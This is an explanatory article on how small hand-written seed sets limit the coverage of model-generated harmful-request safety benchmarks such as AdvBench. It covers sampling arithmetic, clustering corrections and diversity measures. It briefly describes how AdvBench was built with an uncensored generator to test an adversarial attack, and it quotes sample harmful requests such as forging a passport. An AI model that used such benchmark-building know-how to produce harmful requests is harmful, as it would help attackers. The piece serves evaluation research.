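# How Small Hand-Written Seed Sets Limit the Coverage of Model-Generated Safety Benchmarks

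## How a handful of written examples becomes a safety test set

A harmful-request benchmark is a fixed set of requests that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) should refuse or answer safely. Evaluators send each request to the model and count how often the reply is harmful. Developers quote the results when they release a model, auditors use them in their recommendations, and regulators have begun to include them in risk assessments.

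Writing such requests by hand is slow, so many researchers write only a few dozen, show some of them to a language model, and ask it for several hundred or several thousand more. The hand-written examples are called seeds, and the procedure is called seed-and-expand. It produces a large test set for very little money, but a model that has seen requests about hacking and fraud may just write more requests about hacking and fraud.

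### Requests, replies and scores

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split a safety benchmark into two parts. One is the prompt set, which samples behaviours from some list of harms. The other is the scorer, which turns each reply into a judgement. In all five benchmarks they studied, the scorer is a second language model working from written instructions. Suppose a benchmark has *n* requests, and *s*ᵢ equals 1 when the scorer marks the reply to request *i* as harmful and 0 when it does not. The unsafe-response rate is then

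(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

so a model that gives harmful replies to 26 requests out of 520 has a rate of 5%.

The unsafe-response rate depends heavily on what the scorer counts as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, counts almost any answer as unsafe, and under its own scorer the average rate across 13 open models was 97%. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave the same replies to the other four benchmarks' scorers, the rate fell to about 45% under one of them and to 12% under the strictest, which looks for specific harmful detail. Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved the rate more than changing the prompt set did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call this comparison suggestive because the sample of models is small. The choice of prompts still matters, since a standard deviation of 0.099 is about ten percentage points.

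Most safety benchmarks share this basic design. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% score mainly by the proportion of passes and fails, 68% use single exchanges rather than conversations, 81% look only for risks that their makers defined in advance, and 89% run on a fixed set of data. Whatever the writers leave out of a fixed set is missing from the test for every model.

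### Why developers generate items

The simplest reason to want many requests is that larger samples give more precise estimates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The 95% margin of error on a rate *p* from *n* independent requests is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model whose true unsafe-response rate is 10%, the margin is about ±8 percentage points with 50 requests and about ±2.6 points with 520. Evaluators also want results for each kind of harm, and 50 requests spread evenly over ten kinds leave only five for each, which is too few for a useful estimate.

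Writing prompts by hand limits how large a safety dataset can be. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of open safety datasets by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found that datasets with a thousand entries or fewer tend to cover narrow topics and to be written by the researchers who published them. The smallest has 40 prompts. Datasets with 100,000 entries or more usually come from templates or language models.

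Experts are even harder to recruit. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, one of whom had worked with clinicians on mental health. He said the training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation were "extremely hard to organize" around the experts' schedules. He was talking about labelling, but a team that wants clinicians to write the requests will have the same scheduling problem.

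Test sets also become less reliable after they are published. Their contents can end up in the training data of later models, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the questions. New test sets are needed to replace them, and *SafetyFlow* (2025), which gathered statistics on 152 safety benchmarks released after 2020, argues for automating the work on grounds of cost and speed.

### The loop, as AdvBench used it

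AdvBench is an early and very simple example of seed-and-expand, and researchers have used it widely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it in order to test a method of attack, and they describe its construction in one paragraph of an appendix. For the part of the benchmark that consists of requests, the loop ran like this:

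1. The authors wrote 50 harmful behaviours, each in the form of an instruction.
2. They drew five of the 50 at random and put them into a prompt as examples.
3. They asked a language model to write ten new instructions of the same kind.
4. They drew examples again and repeated the request until they had about 500.

Few-shot prompting means showing a model several examples and asking for more of the same. The model that writes the new items is called the generator, to distinguish it from the model that evaluators later test. Here the generator was Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a version of the open Vicuna model without the usual training to refuse. This was a practical choice, because an ordinary chatbot might well have refused to write a list of crimes. The same loop, starting from 100 hand-written examples, produced a companion set of harmful statements.

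Zou and colleagues report 500 behaviours, but the released collection holds 520, the figure given in *Behind the Mask* (2025) and generally used. At ten items a round, 520 items take at least 52 rounds, and over 52 rounds each seed appears in a prompt about five times. Five examples can be chosen from 50 in 2,118,760 ways, so almost certainly no two prompts used the same five, but every prompt drew on the same 50 sentences. The new items did not join the pool of examples, as some do in Self-Instruct, a 2022 method for growing training data from a small hand-written set. Anything in AdvBench that goes beyond the 50 seeds therefore had to come from the generator.

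Zou and colleagues do not mention removing repeats or checking the finished set against a list of harms. The 15 behaviours they print as illustrations are all single-sentence commands. Five concern hacking or malicious software, and two ask for instructions on identity theft in slightly different words. These examples were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate percentages for the full set, but they give a fair idea of what it contains. Auditors later found many near-duplicates in the full set. An attack counted as successful on a test case when the tested model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which a human reader sometimes had to judge.

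Generators have improved much since 2023, and current pipelines have more stages. For *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for language models that control robots and other physical agents, researchers picked a small set of high-risk examples and had several models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3, write new tasks from them. A model then drafted a sequence of actions for each task, a script checked that the sequence was feasible, and human reviewers discarded weak items. This is far more quality control than AdvBench had. But these checks can only remove bad tasks, so the benchmark still lacks any kind of danger that neither the seeds nor the generators introduced.

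The *SafeMind* seeds also came from earlier benchmarks, so one set's narrow coverage can carry over to the next. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Even careful hand curation reuses older material. *JailbreakBench* (2024) is limited to 100 harmful behaviours, each checked to be unique. Of these, 55 were new and 18 came from AdvBench.

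### Three things called a seed

In AdvBench a seed is an example request. Other projects use the word, or the same idea, for quite different starting material.

Some teams begin with a list of topics, such as fraud, privacy or adult content, and the generator writes requests for each. Teams often take these topics from existing documents. All five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, for example, take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers. With a topic list, a developer can make sure that every topic has some requests, but the generator still determines what those requests look like and may write forty versions of the same phishing email under fraud.

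A seed can also be a description of behaviour together with settings. In Bloom, Anthropic's tool for building evaluations automatically, the seed is a configuration file with a description of the behaviour to test for, example transcripts and other parameters. Anthropic explains that in the first of Bloom's four stages, a model reads the description and any examples and works out in detail what the evaluation should measure. Meridian Labs' *Behaviors*, part of the current Bloom documentation, lists more than 20 ready-made behaviours and treats the example transcripts as optional. The user also sets the number of scenarios and the variations on them. Anthropic asks people to cite the seed alongside any Bloom result, which is sensible because a different seed produces a different test.

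Petri, a related Anthropic tool, falls somewhere between these uses. Researchers give it a list of "seed instructions", each describing a scenario. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then plans and holds a conversation with the model under test for each instruction. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios to the library. Because each seed opens its own conversation, anyone who reads the seed list can see which scenarios the audit includes and which it lacks. AdvBench, by contrast, has about ten finished items for each hand-written behaviour, and readers can't determine its coverage from its 50 seeds because the generated items may or may not stay close to them.

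A random seed is different from all of these. It is the number a program uses to start its sequence of pseudo-random choices. In a loop like AdvBench's, a random seed could determine which five examples go into each prompt and which words the generator picks. Changing it would reshuffle the 50 examples but would not add new ones.

### How common the practice is

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half (70) were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 came from human-written templates that a program fills in. One of these, HolisticBias, turns 26 sentence patterns and about 600 descriptive terms into about 460,000 test cases. Fully synthetic datasets, in which a language model wrote every prompt or question, are recent. They make up 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and the generator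 was most often a variant of GPT-3.5.

That figure leaves out mixed cases, so it understates how much model-written text is in circulation. Röttger and colleagues point to a dataset of 1,000 prompts that Llama-70b-chat expanded from a small set of expert-written cyberattack instructions, a pure case of seed-and-expand. By a looser 2024 estimate based on the same catalogue, 45% of safety benchmarks contained at least some model-written items. This is compatible with the first figure, which covers only fully synthetic datasets. The 45% deserves less weight than the coded review because it is an estimate.

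In a newer and broader count, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks of every kind, from arithmetic to ethics, in papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Language models had supplied items for 31.2% of the benchmarks, 43.3% contained new items written by hand, and many had both. In 47.5%, developers had generated synthetic examples to enlarge the set, which Bean and colleagues warn risks unrepresentative sampling. The large 2026 review doesn't update the figure for safety benchmarks, because Yu and colleagues recorded how each benchmark scores and what risks it addresses but not who wrote the items. None of these counts separates seed-and-expand from other ways of using a generator, such as asking it for harmful questions without giving examples, so although model-written items are clearly common in safety testing, the share that comes from a few dozen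 seeds is unknown.

A developer with 50 good examples can use a model to generate 520 test items, or 5,000, in an afternoon. A larger set has a smaller margin of error, but that calculation assumes the items are independent draws from the range of things people might ask. Items generated over 52 rounds of prompting with the same 50 examples may not be independent. If the generator mostly reworded the examples, the extra items only measure more precisely how a model handles requests the evaluators had already thought of. If it drew on its own training to add dangers the evaluators had overlooked, the larger set is a better test because it covers more of them.

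## What it means for seeds to limit coverage

The claim that seeds limit coverage can mean three things. A hard limit means that some requests can never appear in the set, however many items the developer generates. A soft limit means that every request could appear, but some are too unlikely to turn up in a set of realistic size. A limit on conclusions means that including the missing requests would change a model's score or its rank against other models. Evidence for one kind of limit is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, evaluators can reach the right verdict with a set that lacks whole kinds of request, if models handle the missing kinds much as they handle the rest.

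### Why a hard limit is unlikely

A test set made from templates, such as HolisticBias, can contain only combinations of its sentence patterns and terms. A language model, by contrast, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. Any request a person could type therefore has a probability above zero, whichever examples are in the prompt. Many developers exclude the least likely tokens at each step to avoid nonsense. This makes some texts impossible to generate, but better seeds would not remove that restriction.

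AdvBench's 520 items can contain more than the 50 seed sentences they were made from. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (2024) defines the "information gain" of generated data as the information the model adds to what was already in the prompt. The seeds would set a hard limit only if this gain were zero, as it would be for a program that only reworded its input. A gain of zero is not plausible for AdvBench's generator, which had learned from far more text than the 50 seeds.

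Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, studied loops in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and the model trains on those. They proved that if retraining never adds new possibilities, the loop can't find anything that had zero probability at the start. For neural generators, which give almost everything some probability, they argue that the relevant boundary is "effective support", meaning the items with a non-negligible chance of appearing within the available budget. A scam invented after the generator's training ended is outside that boundary for practical purposes, but a person who has heard of it can bring it inside by writing a seed about it.

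*Qwen-Scope* (2026) suggests how large the gap can be between what a model can generate and what it is likely to generate. It started from an inventory of safety-related features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, and measured what share of them different datasets activated. General safety-related generation left a substantial part of the inventory uncovered, while generation aimed at particular features covered 99.74% of it with the same budget. This figure doesn't measure benchmark coverage, because the inventory lists internal features and not the requests of real users. But it does show that undirected generation left out material that directed generation could supply.

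### Generation as a mixture

Let *S* be the five seeds in a prompt, and let *q*(*x* | *S*) be the probability that the generator writes request *x* after seeing them. AdvBench's authors drew the five at random, so the probability of *x* over the whole procedure is an average over every possible set of five:

*q*(*x*) = (1 / 2,118,760) × Σ *q*(*x* | *S*)

Statisticians call such an average a mixture. The same formula holds for a region, which is a group of similar requests, such as all requests for help with stalking a former partner.

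The chance of generating a stalking request, averaged over all prompts, can't be higher than the chance under the prompt most likely to produce one. So if none of the 2,118,760 prompts makes stalking requests likely, drawing many different prompts won't either. The prompts also overlap heavily, since each of the 50 seeds appears in a tenth of them.

A hypothetical example shows how much one seed can matter. Suppose one of the 50 seeds concerns stalking and appears in 10% of prompts. Suppose also that prompts with this seed produce a stalking request 2% of the time, and other prompts do so 0.01% of the time. The overall probability of a stalking request is then 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.21%. Without the seed, the probability is 0.01%, roughly a twentieth as much.

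Research on software bugs provides some evidence of how closely generated items follow their seeds. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) expanded 170 real pairs of faulty and repaired Java methods into 4,275 generated pairs, recording which real bugs served as examples for each. They trained classifiers to tell faulty code from repaired code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored about 0.55 to 0.64 on real bugs when the training data contained nothing derived from those bugs. When Eslamloo and Roy allowed this overlap, one classifier reached 0.83. The generated pairs evidently kept a good deal of specific detail from their seeds.

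Seeds also helped for the one bug type that Eslamloo and Roy tested, where code generated from real examples with size targets resembled real code more closely than code generated without them. But the generator tended to shorten examples of more than about 20 statements, so even some properties of the seeds became rarer in the expanded set.

### The chance of missing a region

Suppose the mixture gives a region probability *e*. One generated item falls outside the region with probability 1 − *e*, and *N* independent items all fall outside it with probability

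(1 − *e*)^*N*

For *N* = 520, this is about 59% when *e* is 0.001 and 0.5% when *e* is 0.01. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulated the same expression as the chance that a model with a known rate of harmful answers gives none during a test. The same arithmetic applies to missed regions.

| Probability of the region, per item | Chance that 520 items miss it | 5,000 items | 100,000 items |
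|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

In the stalking example, all 520 items miss the region about 34% of the time with the stalking seed and 95% of the time without it. Generating more items does help with moderately rare requests. To bring the chance of a miss below 5%, a developer needs roughly 3/*e* items for a region with probability *e*, which is 299 items when *e* is 1 in 100 and 2,995 when it is 1 in 1,000.

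Adding items brings diminishing returns, though, because there are many rare regions. If 100 kinds of request each have probability 1 in 1,000, a set of 520 items will miss 59 of them on average. Avestimehr and colleagues studied a common pattern in which the *k*th most frequent kind has a probability proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. They showed that the number of distinct kinds found in *N* items grows as *N*^(1/*a*). With *a* = 2, a developer needs a hundred times as many items to find ten times as many kinds.

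Adding generated items to the seed pool may not remove this limit. Avestimehr and colleagues studied retraining loops in which early accepted outputs could gain an advantage that compounded each round, so that some items reachable at the start stayed undiscovered. Tying each round to a fixed starting distribution prevented this compounding. Their proof concerns retraining, not prompting, but a seed pool that grows from its own output has a similar feedback loop.

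The formula also assumes that items are independent, but AdvBench's generator wrote them ten at a time. In the extreme case where all ten items in a round fall in the same region, 52 rounds amount to 52 independent draws, and the chance of missing a region with probability 1 in 100 rises from 0.5% to 59%. A model asked for ten new examples may instead avoid repeating itself within the list, which would make a miss less likely than the formula suggests. Mode collapse, a model's tendency to return to a few typical outputs, makes unusual requests rarer in every round and so more likely to be missed.

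### What an estimate of unseen mass can measure

Developers can't look up *e* for a kind of request that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how much a generator has yet to produce. The unseen mass, or missing mass, is the probability that the next draw from a distribution will be something absent from the sample so far. The Good–Turing method estimates this as the share of draws whose value occurs exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate: with probability at least 1 − *g*, the error from *N* draws is no more than 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*g*)/*N*). For 520 items and 95% confidence, that is 22 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors are usually much smaller, but 520 items is still a small sample for this estimate.

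Generated sentences rarely repeat word for word, so the plain estimate would be close to 100% for almost any benchmark. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, extended the theory from exact repeats to near-duplicates. The method checks whether each item lies close to any other in the sample. In a set without exact repeats, the share of items with no close neighbour estimates the chance that the next item will be unlike all the others. If 400 of 520 items have a close neighbour, that chance is about 23%. Yi proved that overlapping neighbourhoods increase the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

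*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a smoothed Good–Turing estimator to estimate how much models know. A model asked to list mathematical theorems mostly gives common ones, and may not give rarer ones it knows even after hundreds of queries. The researchers estimated that models typically expressed 20–50% of their knowledge in the experiments. This is a proper use of the method because the researchers sampled a model's answers to estimate what that same model knows.

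Coverage of real requests is separate from unseen mass. If a generator's seeds lead it to write almost entirely about hacking and fraud, then after 5,000 items nearly everything it produces will resemble something already in the set, and the estimated unseen mass will be close to zero. That estimate would be correct, but the set could still contain nothing about eating disorders, which real users ask about. Unseen mass can also stay high when a generator keeps producing new variations within a narrow subject.

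The same restriction applies in software testing. *STADS* (2018) used Good–Turing for fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to find errors. When no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that one remains, but only for errors within the fuzzer's search space. Avestimehr and colleagues likewise treat Good–Turing as a check on the diversity of one batch from the current generator.

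Estimating what a test set lacks relative to real use requires a sample of real use. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used data from wearable sensors and from 275 hospital admissions. They estimated that situations with fewer than five recorded examples had a total probability of about 95% in both settings. The estimate depends heavily on how finely one divides the situations. It rose sharply when they split 14 activities in a public dataset into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity. For benchmark developers, a sample of real use may also be hard to get, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial requests.

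### How many independent items the set contains

Near-duplicates also make a benchmark less precise than its size suggests. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse nine rewordings, so the nine extra results add little information. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. For *n* items in clusters of *m*, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

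where *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The denominator is known as the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute when clusters are unequal.

Suppose a set of 520 items consists of clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The effective sample size is 520/5.5, or about 95. At an unsafe-response rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% margin from about ±2.6 to ±6.0. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 274.

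Correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.9 across 30 models, so thousands of questions were equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error grew from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and three leading models with scores less than a point apart were no longer distinguishable.

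*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors whenever questions come in related groups. The formula needs no assumed value of *r*. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error for every pair of results in the same cluster, so results that rise and fall together widen the error bar. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

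Clustering AdvBench's items takes some judgement, because each item came from a prompt with five seeds and can't be traced to just one. Evaluators could treat each round of generation as a cluster, or group items by topic. Either choice corrects only the estimate of the score's precision. Miller's framework treats the clusters as random draws from a larger population of questions, but 50 requests written by one research team are not a random sample of what people might ask. A clustered error bar does not account for kinds of request that the set lacks.

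### When the seeds change the verdict

Suppose the missing regions make up a share *w* of the requests that matter. A model's true unsafe-response rate is then (1 − *w*) times its rate on covered requests plus *w* times its rate on missing ones. Pal and colleagues split accuracy in the same way. The benchmark measures only the rate on covered requests, so its error is *w* times the difference between the two rates, which is zero if the model fails equally often on both. If a model fails on 5% of covered requests and 25% of missing ones, its true rate is 9% when *w* is 20%. When *w* is 1%, the true rate is 5.2%, and few evaluators would care about the difference.

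This calculation needs some link between the tested requests and the untested ones. Kaur points out that without one, even a perfect score on the test distribution puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, because all the harm could come from requests that the test almost never samples.

Seeds can affect the verdict even when no region is missing, because their proportions influence the proportions of the finished set. Take two imaginary models and two kinds of request:

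| | Unsafe on fraud | Unsafe on self-harm | Score with 90% fraud, 10% self-harm | Score with 50% of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Model A looks safer on the first mix and model B on the second. The order changes once self-harm makes up more than one sixth of the set. If the generator preserves the proportions of 50 seeds, model A is ahead with eight self-harm seeds and model B with nine. Someone choosing between eight and nine seeds probably doesn't think they are deciding which model is safer.

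Effects of this kind occur in real benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of questions in general ability tests. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Some pairs of models switched order, although the overall shape of the leaderboard could stay the same.

No mix of requests is correct for every purpose. Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. In the chatbot logs they use, sexual content is about 120 times as common as self-harm, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each differs greatly from ordinary use. But frequency alone would give almost no weight to rare requests with terrible consequences, and they want severity counted too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguish degrees of severity.

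How much a narrow seed set matters depends on how much the models differ in safety. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models under different combinations of prompts and scorers, the safest model always ranked in the top three for safety, while one mid-ranked finance model ranged over nine positions. Some of that movement came from the scorers. Still, a narrow seed set is unlikely to hide the difference between a very safe model and one stripped of its safety training, and much more likely to determine the order of two models with similar scores.

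## How diversity and coverage are measured

A developer who suspects that a generated test set is narrow can measure its diversity and its coverage. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, and measuring it requires only the set itself. Coverage is how much of a target range of requests is similar to at least one item in the set, so measuring it also requires a description of the target range. Researchers have proposed many more measures of diversity than of coverage, and the same set can look varied on one diversity measure and repetitive on another.

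### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is

2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

"Write a guide to forging a passport" and "Write a guide to forging a cheque" have seven words each and share six in order, so their word-overlap score is 12/14, or 0.86. A filter that rejects any new item scoring 0.7 or more against an existing one, as in Self-Instruct, would reject the cheque request even though it concerns a different offence. "Explain how fake travel documents are made" has the same intent as the passport request but shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and passes.

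Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words, BLEU calculates the share in one text that also appear in another. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty for short texts. For the passport and cheque examples, the shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and the score is 0.81. Self-BLEU averages these scores over a whole set, so a high value means the texts repeat one another.

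Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. A higher value means more variety.

| Pair of requests | ROUGE-L | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a passport, forging a cheque | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Forging a passport, fake travel documents | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

All of these scores rate the second pair as more varied. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) gives a harmless example of the same failure, in which word-level measures treat "Play the music" and "Start a song" as completely different because they share no words.

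Distinct-*n* also depends on the size of the set. Adding a copy of every item doubles the total number of n-grams but adds no new ones, so the score halves. One requirement for a sound measure in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is that merging two identical datasets should leave the score unchanged. Even without copies, distinct-*n* tends to fall as a set grows, because common words recur. Fifty seeds will therefore usually score higher than the 520 items made from them, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

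For a verb–noun count, a grammar parser finds the main verb of each request and its direct object, and the developer counts the different pairs. The resulting list is easy to read, and 90 occurrences of "write guide" at the top would be an obvious warning. But both forgery requests and "Write a guide to baking bread" count as the same pair, "write guide".

### Comparing meanings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The mean pairwise distance of *n* items is

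(2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ *d*ᵢⱼ

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs.

This average is poor at detecting duplicates. Suppose a set of 520 items consists of 52 unrelated requests, each repeated ten times. Only 2,340 of its 134,940 pairs are copies, so the mean distance is 0.98. A set of 520 unrelated requests scores 1.00, even though nine tenths of the first set is repetition. The Chamfer distance, which averages each item's distance to its nearest neighbour, is 0 for the first set. But it would also be 0 if every request appeared just twice, so a developer can't use it to work out how many different requests there are.

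The Vendi score does estimate that number. *The Vendi Score* (2022) took the idea from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a habitat. The calculation starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* items. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is

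exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four items made up of two pairs of identical items, with the pairs unrelated to each other, score 2. Two rows of *K* are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other two are (0, 0, 1, 1), so the eigenvalues of *K*/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the sum in the formula is log 2. The score would be 1 if all four items were identical and 4 if they were all unrelated. The set of 52 requests repeated ten times scores 52.

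Rewordings are harder to handle than exact copies. If the two items in each pair have a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, the eigenvalues become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 and the score rises to 2.77, so two lightly reworded requests together add about three quarters of a request to the total. With cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of values in the embedding, so a model that produces 384 numbers per text gives at most 384, even for 5,000 completely different requests.

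Developers often count clusters instead. The k-means method sorts items into *k* groups around central points, but the developer has to choose *k*, so the number of groups is not in itself a finding. A common solution is to try several values and keep the one with the best silhouette score. For each item, the silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other items in its own cluster and *b* the average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The score for the set is the average over all items. It measures how cleanly the clusters separate, which is not the same as diversity. The 52 requests repeated ten times would score a perfect 1, while a set of requests spread evenly over many subjects might score close to 0.

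A language model can also do the grouping. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024), a model sorts ten random texts at a time into clusters. Each round's score is the number of clusters divided by the number of texts per cluster, so five clusters of two score 2.5, and the final score is the average over 5,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues found that small language models performed better when their training data had a higher score. This supports using the measure for training data, but a test set has a different purpose. Another limitation is that the same model both produces the grouping criteria and applies them.

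### Volume and entropy

Two measures from 2024 were meant for checking model-written evaluation questions. The Normalized Volume Ratio describes how far a set spreads out. For each of the *d* numbers in the embedding, let *r*ⱼ be the gap between the highest and lowest value in the set. Multiplying these gaps gives the volume of a box that holds every item. The ratio places this volume on a logarithmic scale between a box whose sides all equal the smallest gap, *r*ₘᵢₙ, and one whose sides all equal 2, the largest gap possible. This amounts to

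Σ log(*r*ⱼ / *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (*d* × log(2 / *r*ₘᵢₙ))

Only the extreme items affect the gaps, so adding a thousand copies of a typical item would leave the ratio unchanged, but adding one bizarre item could raise it. The lowest value on the scale also depends on the data, so it differs between sets.

Embedding Diversity Entropy describes how evenly the items spread over the available directions. It uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. If *p*ᵢ is the *i*th eigenvalue's share of their total, the measure is

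−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *d*

The score depends only on each direction's share of the total variation, so shrinking every difference between items to a tenth of its size leaves it unchanged, and a tight cluster of near-duplicates can score as well as a broad set. The score also puts small sets at a disadvantage, because *n* items can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, 50 seeds can't score above 0.56, while 520 generated items can reach 0.90. A developer who compared the two sets would probably see a gain in diversity that came only from the larger number of items.

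The researchers who proposed these measures called them a first attempt to formalise coverage and advised caution in interpreting them. That caution is justified, both for the reasons above and because neither formula includes a description of what the set should cover.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, each with different content, and then to reword one of those replies five times. A good diversity measure should distinguish the varied sets from the reworded ones. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-*n* classified 67–77% of sets correctly, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%. The best embedding measure classified 79–90% correctly, and human raters 81–95%. Distinct-*n* did better in another test, where Tevet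 and Berant varied the randomness of a model's output, but they concluded that varying the randomness mostly changes wording, not content.

More recent evidence also favours embedding-based measures, though their advantage is smaller on well-formed sentences. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 measures with GPT-4o's judgement of which of two small sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o about half the time, close to chance, while embedding-based Vendi scores agreed in 72–81% of cases. But many of the test sets contained nonsense or shuffled words, which a benchmark developer would remove. On well-formed sentences, self-BLEU agreed in 64–74% of cases and the embedding-based Vendi scores in 71–80%. Nonsense tended to raise the scores of every kind of measure, so a high diversity score means little until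 someone has checked that the items make sense.

GPT-4o matched human judgements 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs of four-sentence sets, and the five human judges agreed only moderately with each other. Tevet and Berant found that people struggle to rate more than ten texts at once, so human ratings can't directly confirm a score for a benchmark of 520 texts.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 embedding measures could correctly rank larger collections, each of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, by diversity. They built the collections to differ in one of three respects: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how unlike the topics were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used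 measure, did about half as well on real text as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph Entropy has a drawback for seed-and-expand because it grows with the number of items, so it can't be used to compare sets of different sizes.

The choice of embedding model also changes the results. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their balance with one model, reasonable at both with a second, and strong only on balance with a third. An embedding trained to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic. For safety work, an embedding needs to separate requests by intent. "How do I recognise a phishing email?" and "How do I write a phishing email?" may lie very close together in a general-purpose embedding, and no formula applied afterwards can separate them. Tests on Wikipedia sentences do not check for this, so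 the measures could rank differently on harmful requests.

### Measuring against a target

All the measures so far take only the test set as input, so they can't show whether it covers the harms an evaluator wants to test. Suppose an evaluator wants to test ten kinds of harm, including fraud, hacking, stalking and self-harm. One set of 520 requests has 52 on each kind. Another has 52 on each of ten topics within fraud and hacking, such as phishing, ransomware and card theft. The first would probably score a little higher for diversity, but only because its topics are less alike. A set of 520 questions about gardening, opera and plate tectonics might score higher than both, even though it covers none of the ten harms.

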